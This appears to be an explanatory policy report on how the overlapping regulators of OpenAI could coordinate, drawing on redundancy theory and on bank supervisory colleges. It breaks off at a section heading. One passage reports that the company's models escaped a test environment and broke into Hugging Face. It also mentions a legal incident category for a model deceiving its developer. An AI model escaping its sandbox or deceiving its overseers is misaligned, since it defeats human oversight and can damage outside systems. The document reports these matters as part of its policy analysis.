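# Coordinating overlapping regulators of a single frontier AI developer

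## Which regulators already oversee one frontier AI developer?

Many public authorities oversee a company that trains the most capable AI models. Most of them, such as privacy commissioners, consumer protection agencies and securities regulators, are older than the company. Others enforce recent laws written for AI. Each has its own statute, staff and priorities, and fitting their work together is called regulatory coordination. Banks and drug makers have dealt with overlapping regulators for decades.

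OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is the clearest example of an AI company that several regulators already oversee. Canadian privacy authorities have investigated it jointly. In June 2026, a coalition of US state attorneys general subpoenaed it over the safety of ChatGPT's users (Euronews, 2026, *Multiple US states subpoena OpenAI over ChatGPT user safety amid IPO push*). In October, the European Commission, the EU's executive, sent it a request for information, and was still assessing the reply in early December (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

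### The terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers have mostly used computing power as a proxy. California's frontier AI law of 2025, SB 53, covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. It puts heavier duties on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Those figures come from the archived copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, so a model between the two thresholds can fall under the EU's systemic-risk rules but not under SB 53.

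Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argued that the law should regulate the company instead, for instance based on its yearly spending on AI research. Their best evidence was OpenAI's small model o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics in 2024 and almost certainly fell below the usual threshold. They also pointed out that two states with the same threshold could cover different models if they count differently, for example if only one counts both a failed training run and its restart. Ball has since joined OpenAI, according to the contributor list in *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 report by Ziosi and colleagues on carrying out SB 53. The counting problem is real regardless, but it matters little for OpenAI, which is large enough to fall inside any of these definitions.

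Overlap exists when two or more regulators have power over the same conduct of the same company. Duplication is the narrower case in which overlapping regulators do the same work twice, or make the company do it twice, without adding protection. Legislators often treat the two as the same. In a recital to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, the European Parliament and Council ask that supervision not create "overlaps, inconsistent interpretations or divergent enforcement". But regulators can overlap without wasting work. If two authorities examine the same chatbot under different laws, each may find a fault that the other had no reason to look for.

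A gap is conduct that no regulator can regulate, or that each regulator leaves to another. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the incident. The law defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth concerns a model that deceives its own developer. The incident reveals a gap only if no other regulator can act, and the European Commission may be able to. However, the AI Act exempts research, and Stanciuc notes that legal experts doubt it covers a breach during testing.

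Forum shopping is when a company chooses its legal form or location to fall under a regulator it prefers. EU privacy law makes this possible because the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment takes the lead. OpenAI serves its European users through a subsidiary in Dublin, so the Irish authority appears in the table below, but the location alone doesn't prove that OpenAI was forum shopping.

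Supervision is continuing oversight, with powers to demand information and discretion to act before anyone has proved a breach. Enforcement means investigating and sanctioning a suspected breach of law. Many regulators do both, including the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that applies the AI Act to the makers of large models. The office has held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers since August 2025. The Commission describes these as its first tool of choice and keeps its formal powers, in force since 2 August 2026, for cases where dialogue is not enough. California's SB 53 divides supervision and enforcement between two institutions. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives the safety reports, and only the Attorney General can sue.

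### Who can demand what

These were the main authorities with power over OpenAI in late 2026:

| Authority | Law | What it can demand | Heaviest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | AI Act | Documents; access to models, including source code; inspections of AI systems in its remit | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal or recall of a model |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act (DSA) | Risk assessments, independent audits, data, explanations of algorithms | 6% of worldwide turnover |
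| Irish Data Protection Commission | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Any information it needs; access to data and premises | 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher; a ban on processing data |
| UK data protection regulator | UK GDPR, Data Protection Act 2018 | Information, compulsory audits | 4% of worldwide turnover or £17.5 million, whichever is higher |
| Ofcom (UK online safety regulator) | Online Safety Act 2023 | Information, risk assessments, reports by outside experts | 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is higher; a court order that blocks the service |
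| UK Competition and Markets Authority | Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | Documents and answers | 10% of worldwide turnover |
| Privacy Commissioner of Canada | Federal private-sector privacy act | Sworn evidence, records, entry to premises | No fine of its own; a court can order changes and damages |
| Quebec's privacy regulator | Provincial private-sector privacy act | Documents and information | C$10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover from the regulator; C$25 million or 4% from a court |
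| US state attorneys general | State consumer protection laws | Documents and testimony, before any lawsuit | Court-ordered penalties for each violation, repayment, injunctions |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | FTC Act | Documents, testimony, special reports on a company's business | Binding orders; over $50,000 for each violation of an order or rule |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Securities Acts of 1933 and 1934 | Documents and testimony; disclosures to investors | Penalties, repayment of gains, bans on executives, a halt to a share offering |
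| California Office of Emergency Services and Attorney General | SB 53 | Safety framework, risk summaries, incident reports | $1 million per violation |

EU oversight is the heaviest and the newest. Under the AI Act, the Commission can request a developer's technical documentation and anything else it needs to judge compliance (the European Commission's *Article 91*). If the documents are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. The European Commission's *Article 92* includes the power to demand source code. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, fines for withholding information or model access have the same 3% ceiling as fines for breaching the substantive rules. Since August the Office has also had exclusive competence, with exceptions, over AI systems that a company builds on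 its own general-purpose model, and CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists on-site inspections among its new powers.

The DSA regulates online platforms and search engines, and ChatGPT came under its strictest tier through its search function. The Commission designated it a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, put the search function's EU users at 159.1 million. Most people in the EU who use ChatGPT chat with the model without searching the web. The Commission has not settled how far the DSA applies to that chat function, though Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating it as a "related system"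 whose risks OpenAI must assess anyway. Britain's Online Safety Act, as Parliament passed it in 2023, raises a similar difficulty because it covers chatbots that search the web or let users share content with one another, but not chatbots as such.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares the AI Act's maximum fine of 3% of yearly turnover with 4% under the GDPR and 6% under the DSA. For a developer with $10 billion in yearly turnover, the maximum fines would be $300 million, $400 million and $600 million. California's Attorney General would have to prove 300 separate violations of SB 53 to reach $300 million. Maximum fines are a rough guide to a regulator's power, though. An order to withdraw a model could cost a developer far more than 3% of a year's sales, and Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small for its task.

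American authorities work mostly by enforcement. State attorneys general can compel documents early, but they need a court or a settlement to impose a penalty. State laws usually set penalties per violation, so the total can grow with the number of users affected. The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive practices. A first offence usually brings an order without a fine, but the company can be fined if it breaks the order. The SEC oversees what OpenAI tells investors. Anti-fraud rules already apply when a private company sells shares, and a public listing, which OpenAI was moving towards in June, would add regular disclosure.

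SB 53 is closer to light supervision. OpenAI must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. It must report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The law sets no safety standard that a model must meet before release. Ziosi and colleagues call this approach "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safeguards and officials check the claims. New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier laws, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records, so OpenAI has two more state regimes to satisfy. California may soon go further. In November the state released next steps on mandatory standards, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*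 (2026), but these plans do not yet give OpenAI any new duty.

### Testers without legal powers

Two government bodies that test OpenAI's models are missing from the table because they are not regulators. The UK AI Security Institute, which the British government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has no statutory powers and examines models by agreement with the companies. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is a division of the Commerce Department. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials have recently had to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). This reporting arrangement has raised doubts about the center's independence.

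The wider federal scheme is voluntary too. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reported that the order confers no authority to approve or block a launch. The administration settled the details of the hacking tests in August, according to Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026). By September it had not published the framework, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported.

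Government experts may therefore test an unreleased or newly released model on either a voluntary or a compulsory basis. A developer that turns away the British institute loses goodwill, while one that turns away the AI Office risks a fine of up to 3% of its turnover. The voluntary route has an advantage in timing, because the American order aims at access before release, whereas the AI Office has to show that documents were insufficient or that it is investigating a systemic risk.

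### Three kinds of overlap

Some of the overlap is between regulators in different countries. OpenAI trains its models on large amounts of text that include personal data, and the Irish, British and Canadian privacy authorities can each examine that practice under their own statutes. They would be examining largely the same facts, but the Irish authority can fine OpenAI up to 4% of its turnover, while Canada's federal commissioner cannot fine it at all.

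Overlap between levels of government is sharpest in the United States. California's SB 53 requires OpenAI to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, including the risk of an autonomous cyberattack, before it releases a new frontier model. The federal government wants to test the same model's hacking ability. California's legislators anticipated some of this overlap by letting the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal incident-reporting standard as equivalent, so that a company that follows it also complies with the state's reporting rule. But the federal testing scheme would hardly qualify, because it is voluntary and its terms are unpublished. Relations between the two levels are also poor. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws, among others.

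The third kind is between subjects, such as privacy and safety. Under the DSA, OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the risks its service poses to minors and to users' mental well-being. The obvious way to assess those risks is to study what people in distress, including children, write to ChatGPT. Those conversations are highly sensitive personal data, and the GDPR limits how long OpenAI may keep them and what it may do with them. The Commission judges whether OpenAI has studied the risks thoroughly enough, while the Irish Data Protection Commission judges whether that work intrudes too far on users' privacy.

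## When is it useful to have more than one regulator?

The European Commission and the Irish Data Protection Commission may both examine how OpenAI studies its users' conversations. Whether the public benefits from two regulators depends on what the second finds that the first would have missed, and on whether the first makes less effort because the second exists. Political scientists and economists have studied these questions since the 1960s, mostly by looking at government departments and banks.

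### The case for redundancy

The political scientist Martin Landau disputed the long-held view among critics of bureaucracy that duplication is waste in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He described a pilot who landed safely with a faulty rudder by using other parts of the aircraft to compensate, and concluded that airliners are reliable because they contain so many backups.

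He also wrote that if an organisation had only the minimum number of parts, "error could not be detected" (quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly*, 2021). He argued that managers who settle on one solution too early are acting as if they know the answer when they don't. The warning applies to frontier AI because nobody yet knows which tests reliably reveal a dangerous model.

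*Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) gives an example from offshore drilling. If the agency responsible for drilling fails to enforce its safety standards, a Coast Guard inspection of the same rig may still find the fault.

### What a second regulator adds

Suppose one regulator catches 70% of a developer's serious failures. A second regulator, equally good and working independently, would catch 70% of the 30% that the first one missed, so together they would catch 91%.

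That figure assumes either regulator can act alone. If both had to agree, they would act on only 49% of serious failures (0.7 × 0.7). Requiring agreement does reduce false alarms. If each regulator wrongly objects to 10% of harmless releases, a developer faces an objection to 19% of them when either can act alone, and to 1% when both must agree.

Suppose each regulator relaxes because it counts on the other, and its detection rate falls to 45%. Each misses 55%, so both miss about 30%, and together they catch about 70%. The public then pays for two regulators but gets about as much protection as one would provide if it weren't relying on the other.

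The second regulator also adds little if both rely on the same company report. Suppose the report reveals 75% of serious failures, and each regulator spots 93% of those. Each still catches 70% overall, but together they catch just under 75%. Adding more regulators who read the same report could not raise the total above 75%, because none of them can see what the company left out. Similarly, having four engines protects a plane well against a random breakdown in one of them, but in 1982 a British Airways 747 flew into volcanic ash near Jakarta, and the ash stopped all four.

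### Why regulators might relax

A simple economic model predicts the fall from 70% to 45%. In *Redundancy and Reliability*, each member of a team chooses how carefully to look for errors, weighing the effort of looking against the penalty if an error gets past everyone. One member's care makes a difference only when all the others have missed the error. As the team grows, that happens less often, so each member looks less carefully. How much less depends on how much effort extra care takes. If halving the share of errors a member misses always takes the same effort, the loss of care exactly cancels the gain from extra people. Two regulators who would each catch 70% of errors alone then catch 45% each, and three catch 33% each, if they share the work equally. The total stays at 70%. Under other assumptions about effort, the total could go up or down.

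*A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models agencies that choose their own policies and effort, which political scientists had mostly treated as fixed. In the model, a "principal", such as a legislature, decides how many agencies should handle a task, and the agencies' aims may differ from its own. Extra agencies help when those aims are far from the principal's. They help less if even one agency has aims close to the principal's, and several agencies can then do worse than one, because a sympathetic agency that would have worked hard alone can rely on another to do the work.

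Ting also found that a principal may not need a second agency if it can threaten to take the task away from the first. Gersen (2011), in *Designing Agencies*, explains how the same threat can make overlapping agencies compete. Congress could give a larger remit to the agency that builds up expertise, and might even leave the boundaries between agencies vague to encourage this competition. But Congress often sees only the agencies' joint result, so it may not know which one to punish when something goes wrong.

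These models fit OpenAI's regulators imperfectly, because they assume one principal above all the agencies. Congress could move powers between the FTC and the SEC, but nobody can move them between the Irish Data Protection Commission and California's Attorney General, who answer to different governments and voters. Competition for a larger remit therefore does little to reduce free-riding across borders.

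A similar argument arose in physical security after the attacks of September 2001, when many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear plants. Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that more guards could mean less security, for three reasons: one fault can defeat all of them, each may leave the work to the others, and people who feel protected take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of the three. But Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan had shown only the need to think carefully about numbers, and that more guards might still bring a substantial benefit. Bunn's reply applies to regulators too. A second regulator could be useless or harmful, but whether it is depends on how much the first one relaxes.

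### Different ways of sharing power

Freeman and Rossi dislike the word "redundancy" because it suggests that the agencies do exactly the same thing. They distinguish four ways American law divides power between agencies, and all but the last have rough parallels in the oversight of OpenAI.

| Arrangement | Example from Freeman and Rossi | Parallel for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Several agencies have the same function | The Justice Department and the FTC both enforce competition law | The FTC and state attorneys general can both pursue deceptive claims |
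| Each agency has one part of a larger task | One agency regulates most food, another regulates meat and poultry | Irish, British and Canadian authorities each protect their own residents' privacy |
| Agencies with different missions meet in one task | Border police and conservation agencies work on the same federal land | The Commission examines users' well-being, the Irish authority their privacy |
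| Every agency must approve | A power line across federal land may need several permits | None, since no regulator has to approve a model before release |

Waste is most likely in the first arrangement, but even there the agencies may have different tools. The Justice Department can prosecute crimes, while the FTC tends to seek changes in future conduct. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Underappreciated Dilemmas of Overlapping Financial Regulations* (2018) suggests asking whether two agencies are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, each can do the other's job and the second is mainly a backup, whereas removing one of two complements makes the other's work less valuable.

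Having more than one regulator also makes it more expensive for a company to lobby its way out of strict rules, because it has to win over several agencies instead of one. Freeman and Rossi point out that this protection disappears when every agency has to agree, because a company that captures one of them can then block the rest.

Merging agencies doesn't necessarily remove the overlap. The US Department of Homeland Security absorbed functions from more than forty agencies after 2001, yet Freeman and Rossi report that disputes over drug investigations continued. Camacho and Glicksman (2014), in *Functional Government in 3-D*, argue that reformers confuse three separate choices: how far to centralise power, how much agencies' powers should overlap, and how closely agencies should coordinate. President Obama's 2012 plan to merge six trade and business agencies was meant to reduce overlap,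 but the remits of the new department's four divisions still seemed to overlap. Camacho and Glicksman add that the best structure can differ by task. For example, a government might collect information centrally but leave separate agencies to act on it.

### When harm crosses borders

The argument for central decisions is stronger when one country's mistakes hurt others. *Supranational Supervision* (Beck and Wagner, 2016) models the choice between national supervisors and a single supervisor for several countries when deciding whether to close a failing bank. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose keeping a weak bank open is worth 10 to its home country but risks losses of 8 at home and 6 abroad. The national supervisor keeps it open because 10 is more than 8, but a supervisor responsible for both countries closes it because the total loss of 14 is more than 10.

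Now suppose that the losses stay within each country, but one country would lose 8 if its bank failed and another would lose 14. National supervisors get both decisions right, keeping the first bank open and closing the second. A central supervisor that applies one rule to both will get one of them wrong. So central decisions become more valuable as more harm crosses borders, and less valuable as countries differ more in what failure costs them or how much risk they accept. Beck and Wagner also found an intermediate option, in which national supervisors cooperate, for instance through common minimum standards. This reduces the harm to other countries while avoiding most of the losses from uniform decisions.

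Under the model, joint decisions by countries look more useful for preventing AI systems from escaping tests than for setting how long a company may keep a teenager's conversations. An AI system that escapes a test and breaks into outside computers could do damage in many countries, and nearly all governments would want to prevent that. Countries disagree much more about how long conversations may be kept, and most of the harm from getting that wrong falls on the teenager's own country.

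Governments may refuse to share power even when sharing would benefit them as a group, because some of them would lose. Beck and Wagner found that small countries, even with little influence over a central supervisor, can gain more than large ones from handing decisions to it. By that reasoning, the United States, where OpenAI is based, probably has less to gain from a joint AI supervisor than most of the countries where people use ChatGPT.

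### Competition to be lenient

Separate regulators may also weaken their own rules. Giovanni Dell'Ariccia and Robert Marquez (2006) studied countries that set capital standards, which require banks to fund themselves partly with shareholders' money so that they can absorb losses. As Beck and Wagner summarise it, competition between national regulators can lower these standards, because each regulator ignores the stability that its strictness brings to other countries. The resulting standard can be too low for the countries as a group, even if each regulator acts sensibly for its own.

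A second pressure comes from companies that move to escape stricter rules. Beck and Wagner note that a country with lighter rules attracts banking business, while other countries bear part of the cost if the banks fail. According to the theory, a company gains by moving only if the move frees it from the stricter regulator. How often companies choose regulators this way is an empirical question.

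Overlap can stop a company from choosing the weakest regulator as its only one. *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation* (Camacho and Glicksman, 2019) criticises Congress for relying on better coordination after the 2008 financial crisis without considering more overlap, which could have prevented banks from doing this. Similarly, OpenAI could get a different lead authority on privacy by leaving Dublin, but it would still be subject to Ofcom, because the reach of Britain's online safety law depends on whether a service has users in Britain.

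### Conditions for useful overlap

Having more than one regulator helps most when the regulators have independent evidence. Much of what officials know about OpenAI's models comes from OpenAI, including the risk summaries it sends to California. Another authority that reads the same summaries will probably add less than one that tests the models itself, as the EU AI Office can under certain conditions, or takes sworn evidence, as Canada's Privacy Commissioner can.

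Each regulator also needs to know which failures it must answer for, even if another regulator could have caught them too. Otherwise regulators can easily free-ride on each other, and blame is hard to assign. Gersen observes that it is often uncertain whether one agency, two or none has authority over a problem, and in such cases two agencies whose authority overlaps on paper can both fail to act.

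Finally, the regulators' demands have to be compatible, because a company cannot obey two contradictory orders. If the Commission wanted OpenAI to keep distressed users' conversations for research and the Irish authority wanted it to delete them, somebody would have to settle the conflict.

Coordination helps most with that last condition, but it can weaken the other two. Regulators who share one set of documents, one expert and one draft report will tend to make the same mistakes. Sharing can also reduce the effort each regulator makes. Gailmard's *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* models several legislative overseers of one agency, where a check by any of them informs them all. Depending on how much effort a check takes, they may check less than would be best for them as a group, because each can wait for another to do it.

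Freeman and Rossi are more optimistic and expect close coordination to help agencies monitor one another, since staff who share responsibility for a result have good reason to watch their counterparts. They admit that friendly staff might become less willing to challenge each other, or that one powerful agency might dominate, but they think officials will usually protect their own missions. That seems plausible where each agency must defend its own decision in public, but less so where all of them sign one joint decision, because each can then blame the weak parts on the others.

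The risk therefore depends on what regulators coordinate. They can agree on a common format for document requests and lose almost no independence, but they could lose a great deal if they agree on what the documents mean before each has studied them. A rule that none may act until all agree would lower the 91% in the example to 49%.

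## How do supervisory colleges work, and do they make firms safer?

Bank supervisors have tried for about fifty years to work together while each keeps its own judgement. In 1974 the failure of the German bank Herstatt caused losses abroad through its currency trading. The Basel Committee, the main international forum of bank supervisors, began in response (Beck, 2016, *Regulatory Cooperation on Cross-Border Banking*). A year later the committee adopted the principle that no foreign bank office should escape supervision.

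The supervisory college, a standing group of one firm's regulators, grew out of that work. The "home" supervisor, which oversees the bank's parent company, chairs the college. Most other members are "host" supervisors, which oversee the bank's subsidiaries or branches in their own countries. A subsidiary is a separate company that the host supervises, whereas a branch is legally part of the parent, so the home supervisor has the main responsibility for it.

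Under the Basel Committee's guidance, *Principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2014), colleges share information and plan work but generally don't make decisions. EU law goes further and requires college members to try to agree on how much capital a bank must hold.

### From the group map to the joint decision

If a Swedish bank has subsidiary banks in Denmark, Poland and Moldova, the Swedish supervisor starts by mapping the group. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/791* (2025), the map lists each bank and branch, its supervisor, and its importance to the group. For operations inside the EU, it also covers their importance to the local economy, including whether a subsidiary holds more than 2% of a country's deposits. The supervisor sends a draft to the authorities that may join the college. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing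 Regulation (EU) 2025/790* (2025) requires the supervisor to update the map at least once a year.

The Danish and Polish supervisors become full members, because EU law offers a seat to the supervisor of every subsidiary bank in the EU. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that drafts technical rules for bank supervisors and monitors how they apply them, is also a member. The Moldovan supervisor can only be an observer, and the Swedish supervisor must invite it if the Moldovan bank holds more than 1% of the group's assets and Moldova protects confidential information as strictly as the EU does. Below 1%, the invitation is optional and existing members can object to it, even if the bank holds a third of Moldova's deposits.

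Beck criticised colleges because home supervisors mainly want to hear from the countries that matter to the bank, so a small country can be left outside the college of the bank that dominates its market. The Basel Committee encourages home supervisors to consider a bank's local importance too, but warns that members of larger colleges may share less. Its usual compromise is to have a "core" college, where the few supervisors responsible for the riskiest parts of the bank (sometimes only two) exchange detailed information, and a "universal" college, which gives a wider group a more general picture.

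The Swedish supervisor next drafts a written agreement. It covers what members will exchange and how often, how they will protect confidential information, when they will circulate papers before a meeting, and what they will do in an emergency. Members also decide in advance which kinds of bad news they must share. They can comment on the draft, and if they think it necessary, they test the agreement in a simulated crisis.

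The supervisors then assess the bank's risks together. They agree on a list of indicators covering capital, liquidity (its ability to pay what it owes on time), loan quality, funding, profits and concentration of risk. Each supervisor contributes its findings on the part of the bank it oversees, and the Swedish supervisor combines them into a report on the whole group. For example, the Polish supervisor might notice that local borrowers are falling behind on their loans, while the Swedish supervisor knows that the parent company has little spare money to help its Polish subsidiary.

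The college uses that assessment to draw up a joint work plan, which EU law calls an examination programme. The plan lists the inspections, who will carry them out and when. One supervisor can agree to do a task for another, and one reason for doing so under the EU rules is to avoid duplicate information requests. These agreements are voluntary, and under the Basel principles a supervisor that hands over a task remains legally responsible for it. Each supervisor normally requests information only from its own part of the bank. If the Danish supervisor wants to question the Polish subsidiary directly, it has to tell the Polish supervisor first.

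The last step is the joint decision on capital and liquidity. Supervisors can require a bank to hold more capital than the general minimum if they think it is unusually risky. EU law gives the home and host supervisors four months to agree on the amounts after the home supervisor sends the host supervisors its risk report. The decision covers the group as a whole and each EU subsidiary, and the supervisors update it every year.

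If the supervisors disagree, any of them can require the Swedish supervisor to consult the EBA, whose advice they must all consider. A supervisor that wants a binding ruling must refer the dispute to the EBA before 1 July. The others then wait for the EBA, which has one month to decide. The EBA can also open the procedure on its own initiative under its *Decision on Settlement of Disagreements Rules of Procedure*. If nobody refers the dispute in time, the Swedish supervisor decides for the group, and the Danish and Polish supervisors decide for their own subsidiaries after considering the Swedish view.

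Under this default, no supervisor can block the others by refusing to agree. A Polish supervisor that thinks the Polish subsidiary needs more capital can withhold agreement for four months and then impose the requirement itself, unless the EBA rules otherwise. The Moldovan supervisor has no vote in the joint decision and isn't bound by it.

### How colleges work in practice

The EBA followed six colleges closely in 2025 and sent staff to nine of their meetings. The EBA's *Supervisory Convergence* (2026) rates their cooperation as good overall. Members exchanged early warnings of problems such as falling capital or worsening loans, and the main documents were complete and well reasoned. In most of these colleges, managers from the bank attended and answered questions.

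The review also describes meetings that the home supervisor dominated, supplying much of the information and asking many of the hard questions, while host supervisors could have done more. Some papers arrived shortly before the meeting, which left little time to study them. Supervisors mostly discussed one part of the bank at a time and gave less attention to risks that ran through the whole group. Some colleges settled parts of the joint decision mainly in writing, with little discussion of the proposed figures.

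A host supervisor that says little may agree, or it may be relying on the home supervisor to find the problems. The EBA found one remedy in other colleges, which invited members to meetings with the bank during the year so that hosts could question managers themselves.

These findings have two opposing biases. The EBA chose its six colleges partly because it expected some of them to have room for improvement, so they may be worse than average. But it also comments on and signs their written agreements, so it was assessing a system it helps to run. Its review also measures only how well supervisors cooperate, and a bank can fail even when they cooperate well.

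Banks also have different supervisors for different subjects, and the authority that checks a bank's finances is often not the one that checks for money laundering. The EU therefore created a second kind of college. The EBA's *Report on the Functioning of AML/CFT Colleges in 2024-25* (2025) describes these as permanent groups of the anti-money-laundering supervisors of a financial firm that operates in at least three EU countries. The chair of a bank's anti-money-laundering college sits as an observer in its main college so that the two groups can share their findings.

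Anti-money-laundering colleges have been better at sharing information than at acting on it. The EBA (2025) concluded that they had made supervision more effective but had yet to achieve a key aim, a coordinated response to problems affecting several parts of a group. Most supervisors had also failed to adapt their colleges to how much risk each firm posed, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA final report on AML/CFT colleges* (2025).

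### Does cooperation make banks safer?

The best evidence comes from Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner, in *The Economics of Supranational Bank Supervision*. They searched supervisors' websites and official documents for cooperation agreements among 93 countries, which form 4,278 possible pairs. By 2013, 522 pairs, or about 12%, had an agreement. Among the 441 pairs whose type of agreement was known, the closest form of cooperation was a college for 220, a memorandum on sharing information and inspecting banks for 142, a memorandum on handling crises for 51, and a common supervisor for 28.

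They then studied 197 parent banks with foreign subsidiaries between 1995 and 2013. For each bank they calculated a cooperation index, the share of its foreign subsidiaries' assets in countries whose supervisor had an agreement with the home supervisor. For example, a bank with subsidiary assets of €50 billion in Spain, €30 billion in Brazil and €20 billion in Kenya has an index of 0.7 if its home supervisor has agreements with only Spain and Kenya. The average index was 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.445.

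Their main measure of safety was the Z-score, which shows how far a bank is from insolvency:

Z = (return on assets + equity as a share of assets) ÷ standard deviation of the return on assets

Equity is the shareholders' stake in the bank. A bank has a Z-score of (1 + 7) ÷ 1 = 8 if it earns 1% on its assets, its equity is worth 7% of them, and its return has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Its return would have to fall by eight standard deviations to wipe out its equity. The score rises if the bank earns more, holds more equity or has steadier profits.

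Beck and colleagues compared each bank with itself over time, controlling for worldwide trends and for changes in the bank and its home economy. An increase of one standard deviation in the cooperation index, roughly the change when a bank's agreements go from covering 40% of its foreign assets to covering 85%, was associated with a 24% higher Z-score. That would raise the Z-score of the bank in the example from 8 to about 9.9. The 24% figure comes from the open working paper. The abstract of the published version, Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner (2022), reports the same pattern, including a larger effect for smaller global banks, but gives no effect sizes.

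When they split the banks into a larger and a smaller half, they found an effect only in the smaller half, where the increase was 53%. Because they analysed the logarithm of the Z-score, their estimates imply exact increases that are somewhat bigger, about 27% for all banks and 70% for the smaller ones. The smaller banks still had average assets of $22.2 billion, according to the same economists' article for VoxEU.

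Among the smaller banks, the benefit appeared only in those with a large share of their assets abroad, where cooperation between countries ought to matter most. The benefit came from steadier profits, with no significant change in equity or average returns. The economists think this is because international rules already covered capital, while risky lending is hard to see from a distance, so supervisors gain more by sharing what they know about it.

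Cooperation and safety could go together even if cooperation does not make banks safer. Supervisors might sign agreements because they are worried about a bank, or a bank might move business away from countries that watch it closely. Beck and colleagues therefore looked for something that makes countries more likely to cooperate but does not directly affect a bank's health. They used votes in the UN General Assembly, reasoning that governments with similar preferences cooperate more easily and that a single bank can hardly influence how its country votes.

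The economists scored each pair of countries from −1 to 1 by how similarly they voted. If two countries voted the same way on 80 of 100 resolutions, and one voted yes while the other abstained on the remaining 20, they would score 0.8. The economists used these scores to predict which countries would cooperate and when. They then recalculated each bank's index using the predictions and the subsidiaries the bank had at the start of the period, so its later moves could not affect the result.

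For the smaller banks, the predicted index was still associated with a higher Z-score, with a p-value of 5.2%, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The estimated effect was larger than in the simpler comparison, which suggests that supervisors did tend to cooperate over fragile banks and that the simpler figure understates the benefit. However, countries that vote alike at the UN may also trade more or help each other's banks in other ways, and those effects can't be separated from supervisory cooperation using the voting data. The economists do not call their evidence of causation conclusive.

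The study also can't show the separate effect of colleges, because its index counts a memorandum on sharing information the same as a college or a common supervisor. The index records only whether an agreement existed, so a college that met once a year and did little would count as much as an active one. The economists found no information for 880 pairs of countries and assumed those pairs had no agreement. Their data end in 2013, long before the current EU rules on colleges.

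Cooperation was more effective where both home and host supervisors were strict, though the home supervisor's strictness mattered more. The benefit was more than twice as large where banks had to have a licensed outside auditor check their accounts. There was weaker evidence that each extra agreement helped more as coverage approached 100%, perhaps because a bank can shift risk to any country its supervisors have left out.

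The most worrying result for a company like OpenAI is that colleges showed no benefit for large banks. Beck and colleagues also found no benefit for banks with many subsidiaries, and they suspect that complexity is the main obstacle. Another possibility is that large banks respond less to supervisors because they expect governments to rescue them. An AI developer may have fewer subsidiaries than a global bank, but it is complex in other ways. The same model can run behind a chatbot, a search engine and other companies' products in many countries at once, and the developer may change it several times a year. If supervisors discussed such a company one national subsidiary at a time, as bank colleges often do, they could miss a fault in the model that all the subsidiaries depend on.

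Information may be an even bigger problem. Bank supervisors can compare audited accounts, which follow rules that accountants have refined over decades. There is no equally settled way to audit the safety reports that AI developers write about themselves. If cooperation between bank supervisors helps less without audited accounts, AI regulators who pool unaudited safety reports should probably expect less from cooperating too.

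The drawbacks of more cooperation can outweigh its benefits. In the same study, countries cooperated more when their banks could do each other more harm and less when their preferences and institutions differed, in line with the theory of cross-border harm. These factors affected whether countries formed colleges especially strongly. The economists suggest this is because supervisors can set up a college for a single bank without committing to cooperate on every bank the two countries share.

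### What went wrong in four bank failures

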